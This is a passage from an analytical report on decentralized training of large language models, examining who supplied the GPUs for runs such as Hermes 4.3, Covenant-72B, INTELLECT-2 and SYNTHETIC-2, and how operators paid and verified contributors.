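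Suppliers of machines earned nothing through the network itself, at least at first. Nous had written in January that "cryptographic incentive mechanisms" would motivate GPU owners to contribute. In the design Galaxy Research describes, the software counts each node's verified work and awards points that its owner can exchange for tokens. No training run had used this mechanism when Galaxy's report came out in about September 2025. The companies and groups behind Consilience therefore contributed for some other reason, whether goodwill, publicity, the hope of tokens later, or a private payment from Nous.

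### Hermes 4.3

Nous is best known for Hermes, a series of models it makes by training other developers' models further. For Hermes 4.3, it started from a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model and did all the further training on Psyche. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* gives the number of nodes as 24 and describes them as "spread out through data centers".

It does not identify the GPUs, but the nodes were very likely servers with eight data-center GPUs each. The model needs 432 GB of memory at 12 bytes per parameter. Nous also used tensor parallelism, which divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several GPUs and works well only over the very fast links inside a server. The run processed 144,000 tokens a second, which takes about 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, that would need about 75 to 90 H100s, and considerably more once attention is counted,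 because this model trained on very long passages. Twenty-four servers with eight GPUs each would make 192 GPUs, which is plausible.

The 24 nodes may have come from fewer than 24 suppliers. During Consilience, Nous had asked for servers in groups of eight, and three such groups would make exactly 24. That may be a coincidence, and the node count is equally consistent with one supplier, three or a dozen.

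Nous trained Hermes 4.3 twice, first conventionally and then on Psyche, to compare the two. The Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests, and Nous reports that exchanges between nodes added no time, because each node computed the next step while the results of the last one were in transit. These results are good evidence for the method. The conventional run also shows that Nous already had access to enough GPUs in one place to train the model without Psyche so, as with INTELLECT-1, the operator did not depend on contributors to make the model.

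### Approval as a first stage

Nous disclosed the whitelist in the same posts that promised an open network, and described approval as a first stage. It did not say why it started with a whitelist, but one likely reason is that strangers' work is hard to check. In an open run, some participants may send made-up results to collect rewards, and others may try to damage the model or plant something in it. In May 2025, Nous Research called a practical way of checking participants' work "still an open problem".

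One way to check a node's work is to give another node the same data and compare their results, though even honest nodes return slightly different ones. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and training repeats such operations billions of times. DisTrO adds to the difference because nodes never exchange their full results, so each works from a slightly different copy of the model. Nous therefore has to decide how similar two results must be. A limit that is too strict rejects honest work, but a loose one lets an attacker push the model a little in the same direction at every step. Nous proposed combining several measures of similarity, so that an attacker who fooled one would fail another, and said that experiments would have to determine how much harm an attacker could do within the limits.

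Psyche had a working system of witnesses, nodes that the software picks at random in each round to confirm that the others have delivered their results. Delivery is much easier to confirm than correctness, so a node that sent plausible but wrong results on time could pass the check.

This would be a good reason for a whitelist, but it doesn't explain the minimum of 64 H100s, which probably had more to do with speed and with how many suppliers Nous wanted to deal with. Approval was also not the only option at the time. INTELLECT-1 had no approval step, though it ran on machines rented through Prime Intellect, and by September 2025 Templar, the network that later produced Covenant-72B, was running without approval. Templar's software filters out malformed updates with simple checks, measures how much each remaining update improves the model, and pays contributors accordingly. Galaxy Research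 classified Templar as permissionless and Nous's runs as permissioned, and by its definitions a run with a whitelist is distributed but not decentralized.

There is no clear sign that any Psyche run had stopped requiring approval to join by late 2026. When Nous moved on from Consilience, it described the new runs as "decentralized" and coordinated "with no human intermediary", but software can coordinate runs limited to approved machines as easily as runs open to anyone. Nous did not state who could join the Hermes 4.3 run.

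## Blockchain participation records: who trained Covenant-72B

Nous Research promised an open network but started with a whitelist. Covenant AI did without one and trained a larger model. Its run, Covenant-72B, began on September 12, 2025, and Lidin and colleagues reported the results in March 2026. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which at its size takes roughly eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1. (They put Consilience, the Nous run, at 1.2 trillion tokens, near the bottom of the range estimated above.)

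The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in cryptocurrency for AI work. Bittensor is divided into many subnets, each with its own task and scoring method. Covenant AI operated Subnet 3, known as Templar, which trained language models. Covenant AI has since left Bittensor.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%. Covenant-72B is therefore the best evidence that a run without a whitelist can produce a large, working model, but it is much weaker evidence about how many separate people or companies did the work.

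### How a stranger joined and got paid

In Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, the company invited anyone in the world to take part, "with no approval process required". A newcomer, or "miner" in Bittensor's terms, went through these steps:

1. Create two keys, a coldkey that holds the money and a hotkey that signs routine messages, and register the hotkey on Subnet 3. By Bittensor's rules, registration costs a non-refundable fee, which rises with each new registration and falls in between. The hotkey then receives a UID, one of 256 numbered places on the subnet.
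2. Open an online storage folder and post its location and a read key on the blockchain, so that everyone can fetch what is in it.
3. Download the current model and an assigned portion of the training data, and train for 20 minutes, enough for 30 steps on the recommended server.
4. Compress the change in the weights and upload it before the deadline.
5. Wait for a validator to score the uploaded updates and publish a list of the ones it has selected, 20 at most. Every participant then downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the average to its own copy of the model.
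6. Receive tokens. The validator posts each miner's score to the blockchain, which pays the miners accordingly.

The contributors' pay came from newly created tokens, so Covenant AI did not have to pay them itself. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) gives the split as 41% to a subnet's miners, 41% to its validators and 18% to the subnet's creator. Existing holders of the cryptocurrency in effect paid for this, because new tokens dilute the old ones.

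Lidin and colleagues list INTELLECT-1 as a whitelisted run, which is a little unfair because it had no approval step. But Prime Intellect's instructions led contributors to its own marketplace, while Covenant AI let people use any machine from anywhere. Because Covenant AI also paid them for useful work, it had to assume that some would cheat.

### How Gauntlet scores work and catches copying

Gauntlet is the software that Covenant AI wrote to judge strangers' work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the company adapted it for Covenant-72B. Gauntlet does not check whether a miner followed the prescribed calculation. It measures whether the result helps:

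LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the miner's update, β is a small step size, and L is the model's error on a sample of text. A positive score means the update reduced the error.

Individual scores vary a lot, and a validator has time to test only a few updates per round (five in the 1.2-billion-parameter run). Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested updates against one another and keeps a running rating for each miner, similar to a chess rating.

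Because all the updates are public, a miner could download someone else's and submit it again. A miner could also register twice and submit the same work under both accounts. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each miner particular data to train on in each round. The validator computes the LossScore twice, once on the miner's assigned data and once on randomly chosen data. A model usually improves most on the text it has just trained on, so an honest update should do better on the assigned data. Gauntlet records +1 if it does and −1 if it does not, and keeps a running average, μ. An honest miner whose updates do better on the assigned data in eight tests out of ten has a μ of about 0.6. A copied update came from training on someone else's data, so it does better on the assigned data only about half the time, and μ stays near zero.

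The miner's final score is the rating multiplied by μ, so a miner who copies an update earns almost nothing, however good the update was. A miner who took someone else's update and added a little real training on the assigned data might still pass the test.

Checks that take less compute run on more of the miners. They test whether the upload arrived on time and in the right format, and use a few sample weights to test whether the miner's copy of the model is up to date. In the 2025 version, each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its starting value.

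Some of these defences came from experience. Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, says that somebody disrupted Templar one Christmas Day by sending updates with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. For Covenant-72B, the software scaled every update relative to the median size so that no single update could dominate the average. The attack is fairly good evidence that Templar was open to strangers, since an invited partner would have had little reason to disrupt it.

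None of these tests can identify who owns a machine. If one company registers ten accounts and runs a separate server for each, all ten pass, because each server trains on its own assigned data and produces a different update. Gauntlet penalizes a miner who submits one server's work twice, but it pays the owner of ten servers for all ten, as it should if the aim is to buy useful computing.

The designers expected some people to hold several accounts. In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues explain that the software subtracts the lowest score from each score and squares the result before dividing the rewards. This is meant to encourage people to register a few strong accounts rather than many weak ones. In their example, someone with ten GPUs should combine them into one account rather than register ten.

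That advice is harder to follow with Covenant-72B. Combining several eight-GPU servers into one node requires very fast links between them. Covenant AI also shortened the time allowed for training when it noticed that miners had become faster. An owner of three suitable servers would probably have found registering three accounts simpler, and may have earned more that way.

### How many machines took part

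Lidin and colleagues report that, on average, 24.4 participants were active, meaning they submitted updates, and 16.9 had their updates included in the model. At the minimum of eight B200s per participant, that comes to about 195 active GPUs, about 135 of which belonged to participants whose updates were included.

These are estimates, because nobody inspected the hardware. Some participants used more than the minimum, and others may have used different chips. Covenant AI saw only the finished updates, so it could not measure exactly how much text each miner processed. It estimated the total of 1.1 trillion tokens from the number of miners, the expected batch size and the number of steps. Prime Intellect knew each contributor's total for INTELLECT-1, but Covenant AI may never have known this for Covenant-72B.

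The 1.2-billion-parameter run had used about 200 GPUs, according to Learn Bittensor. A single H100 was enough to take part, so those GPUs could have had close to 200 owners. Covenant-72B's 195 GPUs sat in about 24 servers and so could have had about 24 owners at any one time. By moving to a much larger model, Covenant AI reduced the number of people who could take part at once. The company wrote in *Checkpoint-One* that it was working to lower the requirement for each participant and increase the number of participants.

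In an average round, about three in ten of the submitted updates went unused, which is the gap between 24.4 and 16.9. This loss is one drawback of an open run, though some of it was deliberate. Covenant AI set the rewards to attract slightly more miners than it had places for, so that a replacement was ready when someone left. Gauntlet also rejected updates that looked poor or copied. INTELLECT-1 had no comparable loss, because Prime Intellect used all the compute its contributors paid for.

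Lidin and colleagues describe participation as close to the maximum of 20 throughout, but it was low enough to force a change to the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it gradually on a schedule fixed in advance. Covenant AI's schedule assumed a certain number of steps, but with fewer miners contributing, each step covered less text, so the run needed more steps to reach its token target. Around step 80,000 the team stopped lowering the learning rate, held it level for 13,500 steps and then resumed the decline.

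The size of the shortfall can be calculated from the run's settings. Each miner processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 393,000 tokens. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take 140,000 steps with 20 contributors and about 166,000 with 16.9. The team's 13,500 extra steps would make sense if it had planned on about 18 contributors. At 30 steps per 21-minute round, including the exchange, the extra steps added between six and seven days.

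Although there were more active miners than places, too few of their updates were acceptable, perhaps because miners had fallen out of sync with the shared model. *Checkpoint-One* reports that the main validator sometimes ran out of memory because the model was so large, and that miners then lost synchronisation.

### What a place in the run cost

Few people own a server with eight B200s. *Templar's Exit*, by Own Your Mind, prices the GPUs alone at $240,000 to $320,000. Renting such a server is much cheaper. The price-comparison site Miningboard listed B200s from three suppliers in spring 2026. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) reports the bill for 43 hours on a rented server of this type.

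| Price | One B200, per hour | Eight B200s, per hour | Eight B200s, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vergnes's bill | $2.90 | $23 | $557 |
| Vast.ai | $3.94 | $32 | $756 |
| io.net | $4.99 | $40 | $958 |
| RunPod | $6.94 | $56 | $1,332 |

All four prices are from after the run began, and B200s were newer and perhaps more expensive in September 2025. Even so, taking part most likely cost between $500 and $1,500 a day, plus the registration fee.

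A newcomer also needed some skill. In its account of the earlier run, Learn Bittensor warned that miners who used the standard software without improving it would lose their places. When all 256 places on a subnet are full, the next person to register replaces the lowest earner. New miners are protected from replacement for about 13.7 hours by default. In Covenant-72B, that was enough time for 38 or 39 rounds, which cost $320 to $760 in rent.

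The whole run needed about 5,500 rounds, which would take about 80 days without interruptions. Renting 24.4 servers for that long would cost between $1.1 million and $2.6 million. The actual cost was probably higher because there were interruptions, and the servers still cost money during them. Also assuming 80 days, the work that entered the model took about 260,000 GPU-hours.

The miners' rewards may have covered the rent for all the active servers, which was $14,000 to $33,000 a day. Noda (2026), in *Bittensor's 72B DeepSeek Moment*, writes that Bittensor issued 7,200 of its TAO tokens a day until mid-December 2025 and 3,600 a day after that. Learn Bittensor lists Subnet 3's share as 5.87%. If that share held during the run, and the miners received 41% of it, they earned about 173 TAO a day before the change and 87 after. Noda writes that TAO rose from $180 in March 2026. At $180 per TAO,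 the miners' rewards would be worth $31,000 a day before the change and $16,000 after.

This estimate is very rough, because both the share and the price moved a lot. Covenant AI could also destroy part of the miners' rewards. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that it did so between training runs. Burning half of the rewards during the run would have pushed pay towards or below the cost of renting. But pay and rental cost are close enough that a miner, unlike INTELLECT-1's sponsors, could reasonably have hoped for a profit. A contributor to Covenant-72B therefore need not have cared about decentralized AI.

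### What seventy account numbers can show

The figure of at least 70 participants counts the UIDs whose updates had entered the model. Lidin and colleagues are right that changes of owner can make it too low. When Bittensor removes a UID's holder, the next person to register may get the same UID. If three people held UID 41 in turn, they would be counted as one participant.

But the count can also be too high, because one owner can hold several UIDs at once. Each UID needs a different hotkey, but Bittensor allows any number of hotkeys under one coldkey. Bittensor's guide for miners says they often have several, though it mentions mining on several subnets as one use for the extra keys. A miner who loses a place and registers again may also get a different UID, in which case the same server counts twice.

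The count of 70 UIDs is a lower bound on the number of independent owners only if no owner ever had more than one UID. Otherwise, the number of owners could be well below 70 or above it. Five companies with about five servers each could have kept 24 accounts active and gone through 70 UIDs in a few months by losing their places and registering again. A hundred people who each stayed for a few weeks could have left the same record.

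The accounts' average stay suggests that they more likely belonged to commercial miners than to people who joined out of curiosity. If 16.9 places were in use for 80 days and 70 accounts shared them, each account contributed for about 19 days on average. Renting that much compute costs $11,000 to $26,000, compared with $3,000 to $4,000 for the average INTELLECT-1 contributor other than Arcee AI. But a few accounts may have run throughout while dozens lasted only a day.

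Coldkeys would give a better count. Rewards for all the hotkeys under one coldkey belong to the same wallet, so grouping the 70 UIDs by coldkey would reveal the simplest kind of shared ownership. The data should exist, since Lui and Sun retrieved daily reward records for each of 121,567 Bittensor wallets, and taostats, the main website for browsing the blockchain, has a page that breaks down a subnet's miners by coldkey.

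Nobody seems to have published such a count for Covenant-72B. Lui and Sun's records end in February 2025, seven months before the run started. They found that in a typical subnet, the top 1% of wallets took about 24% of the rewards, so the work on Bittensor can be very unevenly divided even when the list of participants is long. Their figure is a median over 64 very different subnets and covers validators as well as miners, so it can't be applied to Covenant-72B. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, and may not be neutral about Bittensor.

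Even a count of coldkeys would not show how many separate participants there were. A company could create several coldkeys for free to look like several participants, and a group of friends who pooled their money would appear as one. Network addresses might help on other subnets, where miners publish an address so that validators can reach them. Miners on Subnet 3 didn't need to publish one because they exchanged everything through online storage. In one taostats list of the subnet's members, 24 of the first 25 accounts show no address.

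It is also unclear whether the miners owned their servers, and none appears to have said publicly whether they did. The owners of Covenant-72B's hardware, and their number, are therefore unknown. Renting was a known option. MCP Market, a directory of add-ons for AI assistants, lists a guide to mining on Templar that covers getting hardware through Basilica, Covenant AI's own rental platform. The company was still building Basilica early in the run, "with our training runs in mind". If many miners used it, Covenant AI, like Prime Intellect, would have been running both the training and the marketplace that supplied it, but there is no evidence on how many did.

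### How the run came to be about home computers

Press accounts often describe Covenant-72B's training differently from the blockchain participation records. Noda, a software engineer writing for the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, credits "70 independent contributors" who used "commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections" without a single data center. TAO Daily's *Templar's Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* opens by asking readers to imagine thousands of GPUs connected over the open internet. Noda also reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the project "a modern version of folding@home".

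Lidin and colleagues wrote of "commodity internet links", meaning ordinary connections rather than a data center's special cables. The term was accurate, since a good home connection can provide the speeds to which they limited each node. Noda mistakenly applied "commodity" to the GPUs as well. Own Your Mind also pointed out this error, noting that the run used commodity internet but not commodity hardware.

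A count of account numbers also doesn't show that the participants were "independent", and "thousands of GPUs" is at least ten times too high if most participants had about the minimum number. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark estimated about 160 GPUs, which is the total for 20 filled places, and compared this with the tens to hundreds of thousands of chips used to train the leading models.

A server with eight B200s draws up to about 14 kilowatts, and the cooling it needs makes it loud. Someone may have kept one at home, but nearly all of them must have been in data centers or similar facilities. The run therefore still needed data centers, but its servers did not have to be in a single large one.

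Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, introduced the model with Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF* reports that the training run used 20 nodes with high-performance GPUs. They discussed gaming PCs and home mining rigs as a hope for later, once the software could combine different kinds of hardware. One idea was for owners of single GPUs to form mining pools that would each act as one participant.

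Own Your Mind goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that the run was decentralized "between research labs, not between individuals", on the grounds that only an organisation can spend $300,000 on GPUs. Instead of buying them, an individual with some savings and the right skills could rent a server for a week for $4,000 to $9,000 and hope to earn the money back in tokens. Cryptocurrency miners regularly take risks of that size, and they seem likelier contributors than research labs, which rarely have idle B200s.

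### In which respects the run was decentralized

Covenant-72B is the largest run described so far that a stranger could join without asking permission. Anyone who paid the fee could register, and a published scoring method, rather than Covenant AI's opinion of them, decided whether their work counted. In practice, participation was limited by the price of the server, the skill needed to stay in the run, and a maximum of 20 updates per round. A twenty-first miner with good hardware could join, but had to outscore another miner to have its update included in the average.

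Payment for Covenant-72B was decentralized in a way that INTELLECT-1's was not. Miners paid for their own machines and the network repaid them in new tokens, so the operator did not need to find sponsors or persuade anybody of its mission. But this made the supply of machines vulnerable to a fall in the token's price. If the price had halved during the run, miners who were renting would have had good reason to leave.

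There is little evidence of where the miners were. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as globally distributed but, unlike Prime Intellect with INTELLECT-1, do not list countries or data centers. The design worked over ordinary connections and let miners be anywhere, so they were probably in several places. But miners looking for the cheapest B200s may well have used the same few suppliers.

Ownership is the least supported part of the usual description of the run. The blockchain provides a public record of participation that no other run in this field has matched, but it can't show whether the participants had 70 owners or seven.

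Control of the run was mostly centralized. Covenant AI chose the model's design and the data, set the length of the rounds and changed the learning rate when participation fell. Bittensor allows several validators on a subnet, but in the Gauntlet paper Lidin and colleagues explain that, for simplicity, the one with the most tokens at stake supplied both the list of selected miners and the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. They expected to decentralize both later. In Covenant-72B, a single validator still maintained the saved copies, so its memory problems could put miners across the network out of sync.

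## Reports on reinforcement learning with strangers' GPUs: INTELLECT-2 and after

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200s, enough to train the whole model. In reinforcement learning, most of the machines can be much less powerful. In spring 2025, a few months before Covenant-72B began, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning so that strangers with smaller machines could help train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model.

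### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

Pretraining teaches a new model to predict text from an existing collection. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts problems, software marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. An attempt is called a rollout. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle that went roughly as follows:

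1. Machines called rollout workers download the current weights and write 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics or programming, 4,096 answers in all.
2. Software marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, with a deduction for missing a requested length.
3. The software compares each mark with the average for the same problem. In the simplest version, if 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25.
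4. A separate group of machines, the trainers, computes how to change the weights so that answers with positive scores become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The trainers send out the new weights.

The trainers need fast links to one another, but the workers, like the home computers in SETI@home, never have to communicate among themselves. The workers also need far less memory because they hold only the 16-bit weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the weights take 64 GB, while training takes 512 GB. Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, gives four RTX 3090s, gaming cards with 24 GB each, as an example of a sufficient machine.

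Slow home upload speeds hardly matter either, because workers send back text. At 6,000 tokens per answer and 4 bytes per token, all 4,096 answers total about 100 MB, split among the workers.

New weights take time to reach the workers, so they answer with a slightly outdated model, usually two steps old in INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned as well with weights up to four steps old as with current ones.

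### INTELLECT-2's open and trusted parts

Prime Intellect opened one of these jobs to strangers and kept the others on machines it trusted:

| Part of the system | Job | Open to strangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout workers | Write and mark answers | Yes |
| Validators | Check submitted answers | No |
| Trainers | Update the weights | No |
| Relay servers | Pass new weights to the workers | No |
| Discovery service and orchestrator | List new machines, invite them and assign tasks | No |

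Jaghouar and colleagues call the trainers a "trusted training cluster" but do not name its owner. Prime Intellect presumably ran it, on its own or rented machines.

The reports do not identify the trainers' hardware, but its approximate size can be estimated from the work it did. The trainers took about 21 minutes to process each set of 4,096 answers. The requested lengths ran from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, so the average answer may have had 6,000 tokens, or perhaps 12,000 if the model often exceeded the requested length. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about ten with the extra passes that the team's method required. Between 10 and 30 H100s, or one to four servers, could do this at 40% of their peak speed.

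The rollout workers used a mix of machines. Jaghouar and colleagues mention "full H100 nodes" among the faster ones. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of an interview with Prime Intellect's chief executive, describes H100s and A100s scattered around the world, with gaming cards to follow in the next run. This second-hand account fits poorly with the launch post, which said four RTX 3090 gaming cards were already enough to take part. Perhaps gaming cards could join but few did.

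Download time was a greater obstacle to home users than memory. Each new set of weights was 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the workers, at about 590 megabits per second. On a 100-megabit connection, it would take 83 minutes. The trainers produced new weights every 20 to 30 minutes, so a copy downloaded at that speed would be about three versions old when it arrived, and the system usually rejected answers from outdated weights. The average speed suggests that most of the workers were in data centers, though some homes have connections that fast.

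Contributors could join without applying. They installed the worker software, which tested and registered their machine, and then waited for the orchestrator to send an invitation. Jaghouar and colleagues say the invitations were meant to hide the orchestrator's address from attackers, and they mention no screening of the people behind the machines. The software could run on people's own machines, which INTELLECT-1 had not supported, but it didn't yet work on Kubernetes, a system that many data centers use to manage their servers.

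### How the validators caught cheating

A dishonest worker could save money by running a smaller model, cutting its answers short or choosing easy problems. The validators had a check for each of these.

Prime Intellect calls its method for checking that a worker used the right model TOPLOC. The worker recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator then ran the finished answer through the right model and compared the fingerprints. This was up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the validator could process all the tokens at once, while the worker had to produce them one after another. TOPLOC tolerates the small rounding differences between GPUs that made honest results hard to compare on Psyche.

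A worker might still generate an answer with a small model and run it through the large one only to get the fingerprints. To catch this, the validator checked the probability the large model assigned to each token in the answer. When the large model writes the answer itself, most tokens have a probability near 1, but a small model's answer also contains many tokens that the large model rates as very unlikely.

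An answer had to run to the maximum length or stop at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%. The problems came from a random selection with the starting number

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step,

which the validator could recompute to see whether the worker had answered the problems it was assigned.

Validators checked a random sample of the submitted files, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the system rejected it, penalized the worker and removed that worker from the run.

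The marking looks less secure. Workers marked their own answers, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on the marks, which is that they fall within set bounds. A worker that generated answers honestly but swapped the 1s and 0s would have passed that check while training the model to prefer wrong answers. The validators could easily have marked the answers again, and perhaps they did.

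### Eight hundred nodes and four-fifths of the compute

Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 nodes, but Jaghouar and colleagues give no total that would confirm this. They use "node" for any machine running the worker software, however many GPUs it has, so the figure is not comparable to INTELLECT-1's 14 nodes, which had eight H100s each.

The figure of 800 probably includes every machine that joined at any time, many small machines, or both. If all 800 had been eight-GPU servers working throughout the two weeks of experiments, the 6,400 GPUs would have cost $3.2 million at $1.49 an hour each. TBPN Digest puts the cost of the run at about $100,000, which pays for an average of 200 GPUs over the two weeks at the same price.

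The 800 nodes certainly don't represent 800 contributors. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, nearly all by online handle. One handle, @jackminong, matches the name of Jack Min Ong, an author of the report, and @samsja19 is probably the first author, Sami Jaghouar. "primeprimeint1234" looks like a company account. That leaves about 15 outside contributors, who averaged more than 50 nodes each if they supplied all 800.

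Epoch AI's other figure, that rollouts used four times as much compute as training, does come from the technical report. Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio as 4.5 in their results and about 4 in their discussion. The workers therefore did 80 to 82% of the computing, excluding the validators' work.

It is unclear how they measured the ratio of compute for writing answers to compute for training. If they counted the arithmetic done, the workers must have written 13 or 14 tokens for every token used in training, since each token takes two operations per parameter to write and six to train on. That is possible, because the system discarded every problem on which all 16 answers got the same mark, as the model had no better or worse answers to learn from. The ratio may instead compare the GPUs' rated speeds. Epoch AI points out that writing answers uses a GPU's arithmetic capacity poorly because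 much of the time goes on moving data in memory. On either measure the workers supplied most of the GPU time, although some of it came from Prime Intellect's own staff.

The training changed the model's scores only slightly. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba, and raised its score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 76.6 to 78.8. On AIME25, a newer set, the score rose from 64.8 to 64.9, and on a test of following instructions it fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that strangers' machines can do most of the computing in this kind of training, but they did not train a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch.

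### SYNTHETIC-2: data from 1,253 GPUs

In June 2025 Prime Intellect asked for machines again, this time to produce a dataset. In SYNTHETIC-2, contributors ran existing models on a large set of problems and saved the answers for later training. Nobody updated any weights, so it was not a training run, but contributors did much the same work as in INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect promised "no waitlist, no permission required" in its launch post, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), and contributors could either rent GPUs from the company or connect their own.

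The results are unusually specific about hardware. In Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), the company reports that 1,253 GPUs took part over three days and produced four million answers:

| Hardware | GPUs | Share of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 49 servers with eight H200s | 392 | 31% |
| 43 servers with eight H100s | 344 | 27% |
| Everything else, including "numerous" RTX 3090s and 4090s | 517 | 41% |

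Consumer cards were therefore at most 41% of the GPUs, and less if the remainder included A100s or other data-center models. Their share of the memory was smaller. An H200 has 141 GB and an H100 has 80 GB, so the 92 servers had about 83 TB in total. If all 517 other GPUs were 24 GB gaming cards, they would have added 12 TB, or 13% of the combined memory.

The largest model in the project was DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 671 billion parameters. Prime Intellect's software could split a model into stages and run each on a different machine, and the launch post gave a single 4090 as an example of hardware that could hold one stage. But the release post's sample instructions for DeepSeek-R1 describe using either one server with eight H200s or two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. The gaming cards probably ran the three smaller models, which had 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and rated the difficulty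 of the problems.

The system penalized workers 37 times. Prime Intellect presents this as a "false positive rate" of 0.000925%, which is 37 divided by four million. If all 37 penalties were false positives, the validators punished only honest submissions and caught no cheating. The release post does not give the number of contributors, which would be more useful, or say how many of the 92 servers they had rented from Prime Intellect.

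### INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster

After SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect wrote that its next step was another distributed reinforcement learning run, which would lead to "state-of-the-art reasoning models trained in a globally-distributed fashion". Its next model, INTELLECT-3, came out in late 2025 and did not use strangers' machines. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained it over two months on a cluster of 512 H200s, in 64 servers connected at 400 gigabits per second. Training started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

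As in INTELLECT-2, some machines trained the model and others generated rollouts during reinforcement learning. The team used 16 servers for training and 44 for rollouts, so 73% of the servers did the job that strangers' machines had done half a year earlier.

Prime Intellect did not explain the change. The company describes the cluster's engineering at length in its release post, *INTELLECT-3*, and in the technical report, but never compares it with an open run. The two documents give some basis for judging several plausible reasons for the change.

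Slow connections would have delayed remote workers but not ruled them out. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights total 212 GB, which would take 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's average speed. A training step took 25 minutes, so remote workers would have been about two steps behind, but the team accepted answers generated with weights up to eight steps old. The 44 rollout servers also worked independently of one another, and Senghaas and colleagues note that the design could extend across several clusters.

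The difficulty of verification may have mattered more. The team updated the weights while the servers were still generating answers, so a single answer could come from several versions of the model. Without these mid-answer updates, each step took more than twice as long, because the trainers had to wait for the slowest answers, some of which ran to 65,000 tokens. In an open run, a validator would need to know where in each answer the weights had changed and keep a copy of every version. Prime Intellect did not have to check the workers' honesty inside its own cluster.

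The amount of compute is probably the strongest reason. Two months on 512 GPUs is about 750,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.1 million at $1.49 an hour. SYNTHETIC-2 had more data-center GPUs, 736, but over three days they could have supplied at most 53,000 GPU-hours. Contributors would have had to give fourteen times as much, without a break, for a model that people could download for free.

INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME24, compared with 84.6 for the version Z.ai trained from the same starting point. Epoch AI argued that this success "paves the way for larger decentralized RL training runs". The software is suited to such runs, but at the release Prime Intellect planned to move to harder tasks and agents that work for longer, and did not mention using strangers' GPUs.

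### Prime Intellect as a cloud company

The company doesn't appear to have held another open run since SYNTHETIC-2. It still asks outsiders for help, but mostly with writing reinforcement learning environments, which are packages of problems with software to mark the answers. Writing one takes skill but no expensive hardware. By the time of INTELLECT-3, the company's public collection had more than 500 environments.

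Prime Intellect's main business is now selling compute and training services. When it raised $130 million in July 2026, it reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. Intel Capital's announcement, *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, says the company planned "ever-larger compute clusters" and does not mention decentralized runs. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* gives the company's valuation as $1 billion. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs for AI. Prime Intellect bought the startup, Moondream, largely for its technology for running models faster, according to Bishop's (2026) *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*.

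The marketplace survives. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes Prime Intellect as connecting supply and demand for compute, but customers who want it to handle their training use "Prime-managed GPUs" or a dedicated cluster. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Prime Intellect*, a review for SemiAnalysis, still call the company best known for its decentralized runs. (Patel is an investor in the company.)

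*Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) described how more than 2,000 AI agents had rewritten Prime Intellect's coding tool in two weeks. The agents used over 200 billion tokens from a model on the company's own commercial inference service. In SYNTHETIC-2, the company had given this kind of large-scale text generation to strangers instead.

When INTELLECT-2 launched, Clark (2025) suggested that if such models proved good and valuable, "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" might become a new kind of AI developer. Since then, Prime Intellect has instead become valuable by renting out GPUs and helping companies train models on them.

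### Did the outsiders train the model?

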